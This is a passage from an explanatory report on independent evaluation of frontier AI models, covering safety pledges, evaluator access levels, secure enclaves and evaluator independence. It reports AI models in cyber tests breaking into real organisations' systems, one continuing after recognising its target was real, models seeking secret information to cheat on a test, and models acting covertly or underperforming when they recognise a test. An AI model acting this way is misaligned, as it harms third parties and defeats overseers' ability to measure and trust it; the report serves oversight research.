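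Auditors' fees are small for a frontier developer, so they are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Time looks like a bigger one, since no company will hold a finished model for months while an auditor works towards AAL-2. But much of an AAL-2 audit concerns the company rather than one model, and the auditor can do that part between releases. When a new model arrives, the auditor already knows the company's systems and can concentrate on what has changed, so a higher level of assurance need not mean a proportionally longer delay.

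The levels would be more useful to a customer than the phrase "independently tested", but they would be easy to misread. A level describes how sure the auditor is, and an auditor could be very sure that a company's safeguards are poor. The level also doesn't show which risks were audited. An AAL-2 audit of a model's biological risks doesn't cover its hacking ability, so the customer still has to read the scope.

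Auditors also need oversight to stop them from claiming a level their audits did not reach. Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit overseer modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It would accredit auditors, check their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. Without such a body, a developer could choose an auditor with a lenient standard for AAL-2, and customers could not rely on the rating.

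### The Seoul commitments

A public pledge gives a developer another reason to allow testing, because breaking it is embarrassing. After the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, twelve companies published safety frameworks, which explain how they will identify and manage catastrophic risks from their models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria based largely on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

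These scores partly reflect a demanding standard for a young industry, but much higher scores were already possible. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. The frameworks were especially weak on independent checks. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, even though this would be much easier than giving outsiders access to an unreleased model.

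The wording also gave companies a lot of discretion. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say. Several measured their own risks relative to those of competitors, so if one company lowered its standards, the others could follow without breaking their commitments. Stelling and colleagues also found that companies had weakened some commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

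### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The next major pledge followed a series of incidents in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that models in a hacking test had reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI said the models were looking for secret information that would let them cheat on the test.

The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Hamit, 2026) reports that three Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations, in one case as early as April. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with the same name as its fictional target. It eventually recognised that the company was probably real, but carried on. Another model stopped when it reached the same conclusion about a different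 target.

Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, an outside evaluator, had left the test environment connected. Two of the three organisations whose systems were compromised had not noticed until Anthropic told them, so they might never have known without Anthropic's review. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) encouraged other developers to carry out similar reviews.

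UK AISI announced the incident in its own tests on 4 August, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026). Meta also disclosed a testing incident that month, and Anthropic reported a fourth case in September. Anthropic's newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did better than Mythos 5 in a simulation of one incident, but Anthropic still found harmful actions at "concerning rates". The models took those actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to say what they would do in a real one.

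President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the signatories as the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta and NVIDIA, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and xAI's Elon Musk. Microsoft, which has an agreement with CAISI, is not among them. Meta signed, although it has announced no agreement with CAISI. Meta may have found it easier to promise to use an auditor it chose itself than to accept the government's testers.

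The two-page accord has four layers. In the first two, companies promise to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that this monitoring works. In the third, they promise to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether the controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended" (quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). In the fourth, an independent committee of the company's board receives the internal and external checkers' reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

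Evaluators may benefit most when their reports reach a board committee. A product manager with a launch date can hold back a worrying report, but a committee that has received it will find it hard to claim later that it didn't know. That makes a fix more likely, though it could also make a nervous company more careful about what it lets the evaluator examine.

The third layer is vague about nearly everything that determines the quality of a test. Desai points out that it does not settle who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that there is no common auditor or single testing method. The clause also does not specify how long the evaluator gets, whether testing happens before release or whether the public sees the result.

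The accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law, and they have agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

### Whether pledges change behaviour

The record after Seoul is mixed. Twelve companies published frameworks that outsiders could compare, which is some achievement for a voluntary process. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies often respond to public ratings, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators. But the scores Stelling and colleagues assign measure what companies wrote down. A company may do more or less than its framework promises, and vague promises make it hard for outsiders to tell which.

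Developers have a weaker record of keeping promises about access. Although they had spoken in favour of outside testing, METR had no publicly known special access to any model after Claude 2 until well into 2024. Even specific agreements are not always fully kept. SecureBio got one business day less with Astra than OpenAI had agreed to.

It is too early to judge the White House accord by its results, and its effects will be hard to separate from those of the incidents. According to NPR, Anthropic and OpenAI had already said they were expanding their work with outside evaluators because of the incidents. Anthropic chose Accenture about two weeks before the signing. The accord may have done little more for these two companies than formalize a decision they had already made. Meta and xAI would provide a better test of its effect, since their outside testing has been less visible. If they name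 an evaluator and give it an unreleased model for several weeks, the accord will deserve some of the credit.

So far, developers have best kept the promises whose breach would be obvious, such as publishing a framework. Few people can tell whether a company's evaluator was independent or had enough time. The signatories could use their regular meetings to agree on a minimum number of days for testing before release, which would be easier for each of them than making the same promise alone.

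## Giving deeper access while protecting secrets

More time is of limited use to evaluators who can only send the model prompts. Charnock and colleagues divide access into three parts: the model itself, information about it, and time. The information covers the model's training data, the settings and tools it will have after release, the developer's own test results and the safeguards. A developer can provide a lot of one part and little of another. For example, OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict its internal results, but an assurance is much less useful than a full report that METR could check.

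The value of each kind of access also depends on the others. Evaluators with four days cannot study hundreds of pages of internal documents, so documents are of little use to them without more time. Deeper access to the model can make up for some of the lost time, though. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 1,000 times will miss it about nine times out of ten. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the chance directly by multiplying the probabilities of the answer's successive pieces. For example, three pieces with probabilities of 10%, 10% and 1% give a chance of one in 10,000. This works only for exact wording that the evaluator thought to check, and a dangerous answer can take many forms.

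### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (ALs). These describe only what the evaluator receives, whereas the AI Assurance Levels rate how much confidence an audit deserves. AL1 is black-box, AL2 is "grey-box", meaning evaluators can see or change some of the model's workings, and AL3 is white-box. Each level includes the model access given at the level below.

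| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Prompts and answers from several checkpoints and a reduced-safeguard model; the model's written reasoning; a switch for the filters | Main topics in the training data; the developer's standing instructions to the model; how the safeguards work and perform; statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days | Does the model have obvious dangerous abilities or weaknesses? |
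| AL2 | Fine-tuning; log-probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | Settings for tools and data; detailed descriptions of internal test methods | At least 20 business days | What could the model do with further training? Where do its safeguards fail? |
| AL3 | All internal workings; more flexible fine-tuning; the filters themselves | Detailed contents of the training data; full internal reports and transcripts | More than 20 business days | Is the model hiding an ability? Do the developer's own results hold up? |

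AL1 might suit a minor update, AL2 a model with a large jump in ability, and AL3 a model whose release depends on the test results. Charnock and colleagues also match the levels to three readings of the EU's requirement for "appropriate" access.

Most outside tests whose length is known have been too short to meet even the lowest access level. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found no sign that any frontier developer had given outsiders more than 20 business days. Developers have come closer to meeting the requirements for model access. They have at various times offered fine-tuning, log-probabilities and some control over sampling, and OpenAI and Anthropic have shown government testers how their filters are built and how those filters score particular prompts. Charnock and colleagues therefore consider AL2 clearly achievable. But an evaluator needs all of this access together before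 a release, and developers have mostly offered it piecemeal.

The labels are already causing some confusion. The RUSI report by Hurel and colleagues uses the same three levels but puts the model's full written reasoning in AL2, while Charnock and colleagues put it in AL1. A contract should list the access it grants rather than just cite a level.

### How a refusal can look like inability

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 100 virus-engineering tasks, and the developer's policy calls for stronger protections if the model can complete 50 of them. The release version refuses 92 tasks, attempts eight and completes two. A report that the model scored 2% would make it look harmless. The evaluator then gets a version with reduced safeguards, which attempts all 100 tasks and completes 55. The model was already above the threshold, but the first test mostly measured how often it refused.

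Both results are useful if readers know which is which. Together they show that the safeguards blocked 53 of the 55 tasks the model could do, at least when the evaluator asked plainly. Someone with a good jailbreak might get help with most of the 55. Reporting only the 2% figure would wrongly suggest that the model is safe, while reporting only the 55% figure would exaggerate what an ordinary user could get from it.

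The model's written reasoning also helps, because it can show whether a poor answer comes from ignorance or a decision not to help. Even 55 may be too low because fine-tuning might raise it further, which is one of the main reasons to ask for AL2.

### The case for white-box access

Evaluators can easily see when a model refuses a request, but it is harder to catch a model that behaves well because it has recognised a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), argues that evaluators need white-box access to deal with this. Its argument concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely difficult or impossible.

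Apollo's best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 and measured how often it then took covert actions. The rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed reasoning about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted it. This reasoning affected the model's behaviour, so an ordinary test could have understated how often the model acts covertly by almost half.

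A model may also recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic looked for this in Claude Mythos Preview, partly with probes, which detect patterns in a model's activations (the numbers it computes while producing an answer). It found a rate of 6.5% for unwritten recognition, compared with 0.8% for written recognition. When Anthropic used a technique called steering to suppress the patterns linked to recognising tests, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common.

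Apollo Research wants developers to give outside evaluators access to a model's activations by default whenever there is reason to suspect that the model recognises tests or deliberately underperforms. If a developer's own testers use steering, outsiders should get an equivalent tool. More generally, outsiders should have the same kinds of access as internal testers unless the developer can show that they don't need it or that an alternative works equally well.

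The most serious objection is security. Charnock and colleagues warn that activations and gradients (numbers that show how a small change to each weight would affect the result) could help someone reconstruct parts of a model, and possibly its weights. Apollo expects protected, isolated environments to solve this but leaves the technical details to future research. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box testing on a closed model.

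The meaning of the new measurements is also uncertain. A probe can pick up some other pattern instead of the model's recognition that it is being tested. Steering makes a model slightly different from the one the public will use, so some of its misbehaviour may be a side effect of the steering. White-box work is also slow, and an evaluator might barely get its tools running in a four-day test. Apollo specialises in tests for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends.

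But some of the access Apollo wants is less risky than "white-box access" sounds. The o3 experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which a developer can allow without handing over any weights. A developer could also run steering on its own servers and let evaluators turn it on or off. These tools may now be more useful than probes. Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in nearly all of UK AISI's tests, so evaluators need to learn how it would act without that suspicion more than they need a probe to detect it.

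### Where secrets could leak

Hurel and colleagues rated each kind of access as a low, medium or high risk for each kind of leak or misuse, after holding three workshops in late 2025 and consulting 39 experts in all. They rated permission to change the model's internal workings as the riskiest overall, because a malicious evaluator could remove safeguards or insert a backdoor, a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They rated permission to read the weights as a high risk for theft.

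Ordinary queries are among the safest kinds of access, but they still carry some risk. A competitor can train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. OpenAI has said that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have distilled OpenAI's models through the normal customer interface. Turning evaluators away doesn't prevent distillation if the developer sells the same answers to customers.

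Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is unlikely to pose significant security risks. These ratings seem to conflict with that view because AL2 includes fine-tuning, which changes the model. The disagreement mostly disappears if evaluators fine-tune a temporary copy on the developer's servers, because any damage is then limited to a copy that nobody else will use.

The ratings are expert judgements of how much each kind of access would help an attacker, not how likely an attack is. A developer therefore can't use them to calculate the expected cost of leaks in the inequality that determines whether it grants access. Many of the report's examples come from outside model evaluation, and it does not cover government testers. It recommends dozens of protections, assigning the technical ones to developers and most of the procedures and contract terms to both sides. Several are routine in cybersecurity,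 but Hurel and colleagues did not test how well the protections work together in frontier model evaluations.

### Protecting the model

The most important protection is to keep the weights on the developer's computers. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. If the researchers had worked on Meta's servers, they would have had no file to leak. Hosting the test requires the developer to provide machines and engineers' time to get the evaluator's software running. The test can be just as good if evaluators can install their own tools, but the developer can normally see what happens on its machines, including the test questions.

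A stricter option is an interface that accepts certain requests and returns only the results. An evaluator might request log-probabilities, or submit training examples and then test the fine-tuned copy, without getting access to the weights. Someone has to build the interface, though, and evaluators can make only the requests that its designers foresaw. Some secrets could still leak through it, so a developer may want to limit how many log-probabilities it returns.

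Secure rooms are better suited to a couple of days of reading documents than to weeks of tests. Evaluators can read training records or internal reports at the developer's offices, with an escort and no wireless devices, which makes the documents hard to copy. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) lists the need for a secure facility as one reason current forms of outside research are hard to expand. Evaluators have to travel, the developer has to supervise them, and they cannot easily consult a colleague or use their own software.

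Secure rooms and servers do less to stop someone who plans to steal or misuse what they learn. Vetting evaluators' staff reduces that risk, and is especially reasonable before they use a model with reduced safeguards. Vetting takes time, so evaluators should complete it before the model is ready. Strict vetting may also exclude foreigners or people with unusual careers, some of whom may have rare skills that a test needs. And it doesn't help if someone steals a vetted person's password. Physical security keys and accounts that expire automatically reduce that danger while barely interfering with the test.

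Developers can also divide duties among an evaluator's staff so that no one person knows enough to do serious damage. One person might fine-tune the model while another studies the filters, which makes it harder for either to assemble a complete guide to misusing the model. Dividing duties is difficult for an evaluator with only three qualified people. It can also weaken the test, because the person who notices an odd result may lack the access needed to explain it. It therefore makes most sense for a few dangerous combinations of access.

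A liaison officer, an employee who handles all dealings with the evaluator, mainly saves staff time. The role also prevents accidental disclosures, because questions go to someone who knows what evaluators may see rather than to whichever engineer is free. One salary is a small cost for a frontier developer. Testing usually benefits from quicker answers, unless the liaison delays awkward requests. Evaluators could guard against this by publishing a list of requests the developer refused.

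Logs record who connected, which files they opened and what they did. They can't stop a leak, but they help a developer trace one, and people tend to be more careful when their actions are recorded. Hurel and colleagues also suggest reviewing evaluators' queries for suspicious patterns. Storing logs is cheap, but reviewing them takes skilled people. Full logs can also seriously compromise the test, because they give the developer a copy of the evaluator's questions. A developer could record only times, accounts and volumes, or let a third party keep the full log and open it after a suspected breach.

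Finally, developers can widen access as they come to trust an evaluator. A new evaluator starts with black-box access and gets more once it has handled secrets well. METR first tested an Anthropic model in 2023 and had employee-like access at the company by 2026. Starting small limits the harm a careless newcomer can do and requires little of the developer. But a newcomer may get only shallow access to a model that needs deep testing, and an evaluator that wants wider access has a reason to be lenient. Developers could help by saying in advance what earns wider access, such as two tests without a security lapse, so that evaluators know their findings won't count against them.

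### Hiding the test from the developer

Most of these measures protect the developer's secrets but may expose the evaluator's. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both sides need protection and that current methods neglect evaluators. A developer that sees the evaluator's test questions could accidentally train a model on them, and a dishonest developer could teach the model to underperform or behave safely on those tasks.

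A secure enclave can protect both the developer's model and the evaluator's questions. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the computer cannot read it. The chip's manufacturer builds in a secret key, which the enclave uses to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the evaluator each check that the fingerprint matches software they have approved. The developer then uploads the model, and the evaluator uploads the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

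The code that runs the model may itself be secret, but an evaluator who cannot read it cannot be sure that it won't copy the test questions out of the enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting the developer hide parts of the code if software first checks that those parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined, which makes software called PySyft for this kind of work, tried an enclave with UK AISI and Anthropic. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a very small trial with GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset, with no real secrets at stake. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and the participants spent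 the rest of the time preparing and approving the test.

Google DeepMind went further in August 2026 by announcing a test with real secrets on both sides (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on questions that the benchmark organisation MLCommons had never shown to any model. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions about harmful content. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the questions nor the answers.

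This was a real advance, but the test did not take place before release. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* dates a preview of the model to June 2025, more than a year before the test. The security also had gaps. Removing all of Google's proprietary code would have taken too much engineering, so some of it was neither inspected nor on the approved list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The evaluators also relied on Google's services to sign and verify the report on the enclave's software.

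That last gap matters because an enclave is secure only if the cloud company and the chipmaker don't collude, and here Google was both the cloud company and the model's owner. Google had little reason to cheat in a pilot it wanted to succeed. But evaluators would be wise to insist on an independent verifier for a test that could stop a major release.

The pilot also did more to protect the test than to give evaluators deeper access. They sent questions and received answers, much as they would with black-box access. In principle, an enclave could let them examine activations and take away only their conclusions, but they would first need a version that works for the largest models, which run on many chips at once. Encryption is a minor obstacle, since it slows the computing by less than 5%. Trask and colleagues see legal agreements and code review as the main bottleneck.

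CAISI is at an earlier stage. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) announced a research agreement on 27 March to study tests in which the model, the data or the questions must stay confidential. CAISI and OpenMined will use PySyft, and CAISI hopes the work will inform voluntary standards. The announcement reported no results. It gave effects on workers' productivity as an example of what they might measure, so the first uses may be quite different from testing an unreleased model for dangerous abilities.

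### Starting early and reusing contracts

Enclaves, vetting and special interfaces all take time to set up, which is another reason to begin before the model is finished. Suppose a full test takes 20 business days. If evaluators start once the model is ready and the developer waits for their report, the release is delayed by 20 days. If they start 15 days earlier on a checkpoint and keep the last five days for the final version, they still get 20 days, but the release is delayed by only five.

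The drawback of testing an early checkpoint is that the results may not hold for the final version, but repeating some of the tests shows how much has changed. Suppose the checkpoint completes 60 of 200 tasks, including 12 of the 40 that evaluators randomly choose to repeat. If the final version completes 13 of those 40, the earlier results are probably still roughly right. If it completes 20, the results for the other 160 tasks are out of date, and the evaluators need more time.

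The contract should specify how big a change triggers an extension. Otherwise, the launch date will determine whether evaluators get more time. A random sample of tests can miss a new skill that affects only a few tasks, so evaluators should also repeat the tests on which the model came closest to a dangerous threshold.

Developers could also run tests throughout training. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove that particular automated tests ran at regular intervals, without revealing the model to the evaluator or the questions to the developer. Evaluators would then see how quickly an ability was growing and could better estimate its level at launch. The hardware remains a proposal, though engineers have used existing enclaves to prototype the part that keeps both sides' secrets. Automated tests would also miss anything that takes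 a skilled person to find.

Reusable contracts save time without changing which model evaluators test. A developer and an evaluator could agree once on confidentiality, security, publication and legal protection, then add a page for each new model listing the version, access and dates. If they use an enclave, they could also reuse code that both have approved, checking the fingerprint to detect any changes. This could save considerable time if Trask and colleagues are right about the bottleneck.

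But a standard contract that lists the tools and settings evaluators may use will omit whatever is new in the next model, and they could end up testing an agent as though it were a chatbot. The page for each model should therefore let evaluators request access that the main contract did not foresee. Hurel and colleagues warn that access which outlasts its purpose makes every other security risk worse, so the evaluators' accounts should expire after each test even though the contract continues.

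## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluators

Secure servers and better contracts can let evaluators examine more, but the developer still usually chooses the evaluators. It may also pay them and have a say in what they publish. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI negotiated with several evaluators over how much of this control to give up, and the two companies agreed to noticeably different terms.

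### What makes an evaluator qualified

A qualified evaluator knows enough to run a good test, can keep the model and its secrets safe, and is independent enough for outsiders to believe the result.

No single organisation has the expertise to evaluate everything that matters about an AI developer, so it makes little sense to certify an evaluator as qualified in general. SecureBio's staff can judge what a model knows about viruses, but they may be the wrong people to check how a company monitors its AI agents. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology and several colleagues wrote guidelines on AI evaluation for policymakers, which Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) summarises. They think proper evaluation takes experts in subjects as different as privacy, mental health and cybersecurity, and they want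 auditors to examine a company's internal incentives as well as its technology. Anthropic also wants evaluators to understand how a test can go wrong, for example when a model only pretends to share its developer's aims, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

Security is easier to check, though it would be too strict to require that an evaluator has never had an incident. METR disclosed two in 2026. Attackers stole a key that let them use publicly available models at METR's expense, and later they systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Developers have had worse breaches, so a fairer standard would be to require evaluators to have protections that match the access they get and to disclose failures promptly.

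Independence is hard to define. The test in METR's policy is whether a reasonable outsider who knew every detail of a staff member's ties would trust the assessment materially less. Many of its staff have such ties. NPR reports that METR works out of a research centre that also hosts some AI company employees, and that people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with company staff. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right expertise will probably have come into contact with the companies during their careers.

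A ban on all ties would therefore exclude many of the best evaluators. A better rule would ban ties that reward a favorable result, such as shares in the developer, a pending job offer from it or a fee that depends on the findings, and require disclosure of the others. The ban on shares would be hard to apply to former employees of AI companies, who often can't sell their shares for some time after they leave (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025, *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*). An evaluator could assign them only to other developers' models, but those developers might be rivals of their old employer.

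### Why candour is costly

Even an evaluator with no shares in a company and no friends there has a strong reason to be gentle, because it wants to test the next model. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in." METR, which takes no payment from AI companies, has acknowledged that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them.

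An evaluator that writes a harsh report can lose access to the developer's models, while most of the benefit of the report goes to the public. This can lead the evaluator to soften its report even if the developer never threatens anyone. Without changing any numbers, it might put the worst finding on page 30 or call a risk "notable" instead of "serious".

Letting developers choose their evaluators can bias results even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators would judge the same model, and three would find its safeguards adequate while two would not. A developer that knows their methods and past reports can pick one of the three, so the public hears only the favourable view. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of bonds could shop around for the rating they wanted.

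### Selection, accreditation and assignment

Letting developers choose their evaluators is quick, and developers usually know what expertise a new model requires. Developers will also share more with people they trust, as Anthropic has with METR, so evaluators assigned by a third party would probably see less at first.

Accreditation adds a check on competence. An outside body, such as the overseer that Brundage and colleagues propose, decides who meets a minimum standard, and developers choose from its list. California took a small step in this direction in September 2026 with a law that creates a registry of evaluators. A list keeps out unqualified firms, but the developer can still pick the most lenient evaluator on it. Before 2008, the US Securities and Exchange Commission officially recognized the large bond-rating agencies, and bond sellers still chose among them to get favorable ratings.

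If a third party picks the evaluator, ideally at random from a qualified list, developers can't shop for a lenient one, and lenient evaluators get no more work than strict ones. But the lists would be very short. If only three organisations can test properly for scheming, and one has a conflict of interest and another is busy, only one is left to pick. Developers may also have good grounds to refuse a particular evaluator, such as one in which a competitor has invested. The third party could let developers object for a stated reason and then rule on each objection, since an unlimited right to object would let them shop for evaluators again.

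A simpler improvement is to use several evaluators for the same risk and publish their disagreements. The developer then gains less from picking a lenient evaluator, unless it picks only lenient ones. This takes more of the developer's time and more staff time from evaluators, who are already short of staff. None of these methods helps much if the developer can decline to be tested.

### From Amodei's essay to the METR agreement

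On 12 September 2026, after a summer in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems, Dario Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. In his essay, he proposed embedded evaluators as the first step and said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", as Reuters later reported. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would also bring in evaluators with "employee-like access", and OpenAI said within days that they should have "editorial independence".

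Anthropic announced its partnership with Accenture on 18 September. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would attack Anthropic's newest models to look for weaknesses, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. That is at least $200 million a year from each, or 20 times CAISI's annual budget. However, Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes the money as an investment in AI safety, which could include much besides evaluation.

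Accenture was already a close business partner of Anthropic. In December 2025 the two companies had formed a business group to sell Claude to large organisations, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained to use it. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. If Faculty reported that Claude was dangerous, its parent company, Accenture, could lose sales. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed this conflict of interest. Anthropic was more open about the payment, saying that a pooled fund or government should pay evaluators, but that it would pay Accenture directly because neither source existed yet.

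On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 researchers and heads of evaluation organisations published an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They set out five conditions:

- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. No frontier developer should own or govern them, do other significant business with them or make their pay depend on what they find.
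- Each developer should embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with each other and with company staff.
- Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. They should be able to speak to the company's board without a filter, and the company should have only a limited time to request redactions.
- Developers should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, and evaluators' funding should survive such conclusions.
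- Evaluators should have access equivalent to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, including private conversations with staff. Customers' sensitive data would be an exception.

The Accenture deal clearly fails the condition about other business. Several signatories run nonprofits that compete with Accenture for this kind of work, so they stood to gain from a rule that excluded it. But others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, had no such interest. The rule also resembles ones that financial auditors have been subject to since the Enron scandal. Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned millions in consulting fees from the company. There are now more than 200 signatories.

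Private negotiations were going less smoothly than the public statements suggested. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish, to prevent leaks of trade secrets. One of these people said the parties had also discussed having company employees watch embedded teams at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

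Both ideas would reduce leaks but have serious drawbacks. Few employees will speak frankly about their employer's safety problems while a colleague watches. A ban on working for two companies at once would make it harder for evaluators to compare developers, so it would be easier to justify for individuals than for organisations.

Anthropic replied that Reuters' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it only redacted confidential information and was not asking to approve the full text of anyone's report. But a contract that Reuters saw can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. If a contract defines "confidential" broadly enough, a developer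 may be able to remove the evidence for an evaluator's conclusions even if it has no power over the conclusions themselves.

One of Reuters' sources said the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had begun to change by 8 October. On 14 October METR published its own proposed terms. It wanted developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to publicly disclose any redactions and limits on access. For experiments on unreleased models, it asked for code and computing access similar to that of an employee studying the same questions. The next day, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company hardware and access roughly equivalent to that of its own risk assessment teams.

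### Anthropic's three tiers

The METR agreement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing for outside evaluators, as Reuters reported.

| Tier | What evaluators see | Who approves publication | Redactions | Known member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | What they need for a narrow investigation | Anthropic | Anthropic can withhold approval of the whole report | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | Nobody; the evaluator decides | Anthropic can require them; the evaluator can challenge them publicly | None named |
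| Third | Roughly what an employee on a risk team sees | Nobody; the evaluator decides | Much as in the second tier, within narrow categories agreed in advance | METR |

Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors, but says it will generally try to share details when there is a strong enough reason. The team's six members are also walled off from the rest of METR, including METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects.

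Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing what the passage contained. METR has already assessed redactions in its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks from Claude Opus 4.6. It read the unredacted version, then assessed the redactions, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons (METR, 2026). For another review, of the risks from automated AI research, METR had access to five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

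This is much better than leaving readers to guess what was redacted, because someone outside the company has read it. But if METR objects to a redaction, Anthropic can still keep it, and no one settles the dispute, so readers have to decide whom to trust. A referee allowed to read the passage could rule on such cases, much as a judge reads disputed documents in private before deciding whether the other side may have them.

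The first tier gives Anthropic much more power because it must approve the evaluator's report. SecureBio is working under this tier to review the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after publishing a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic's reason for requiring approval is that new evaluators are still learning how its models work. They may well make mistakes, but a right to comment would be enough to correct those. A right to approve also lets Anthropic suppress an accurate report, which is hard to reconcile with SecureBio's commitment under AEF-1 to control the wording of what it publishes. The damage would be smaller if evaluators could always announce that they had finished a review and that Anthropic had not approved it.

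Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio wider access and publication rights after SecureBio reviews a chapter of Anthropic's report. This gives SecureBio a reason to hold back criticism, since a harsh review could hurt its chances of getting them.

Faculty's position is less clear. Anthropic said all its partnerships other than the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Faculty has the largest budget of the evaluators, but for now it seems to have less freedom than METR, a nonprofit that Anthropic does not pay.

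A week after the announcement, the law professor Evelyn Aswad (2026) asked in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, published in the online journal Just Security, whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight. The METR terms are fairly reassuring about publication but weak on permanence, since Anthropic designed the tiers and decides which evaluator belongs in each. Anthropic could presumably also end the arrangement, and the public would then lose its best source of information when it most wanted to know why the arrangement had ended.

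### OpenAI's terms

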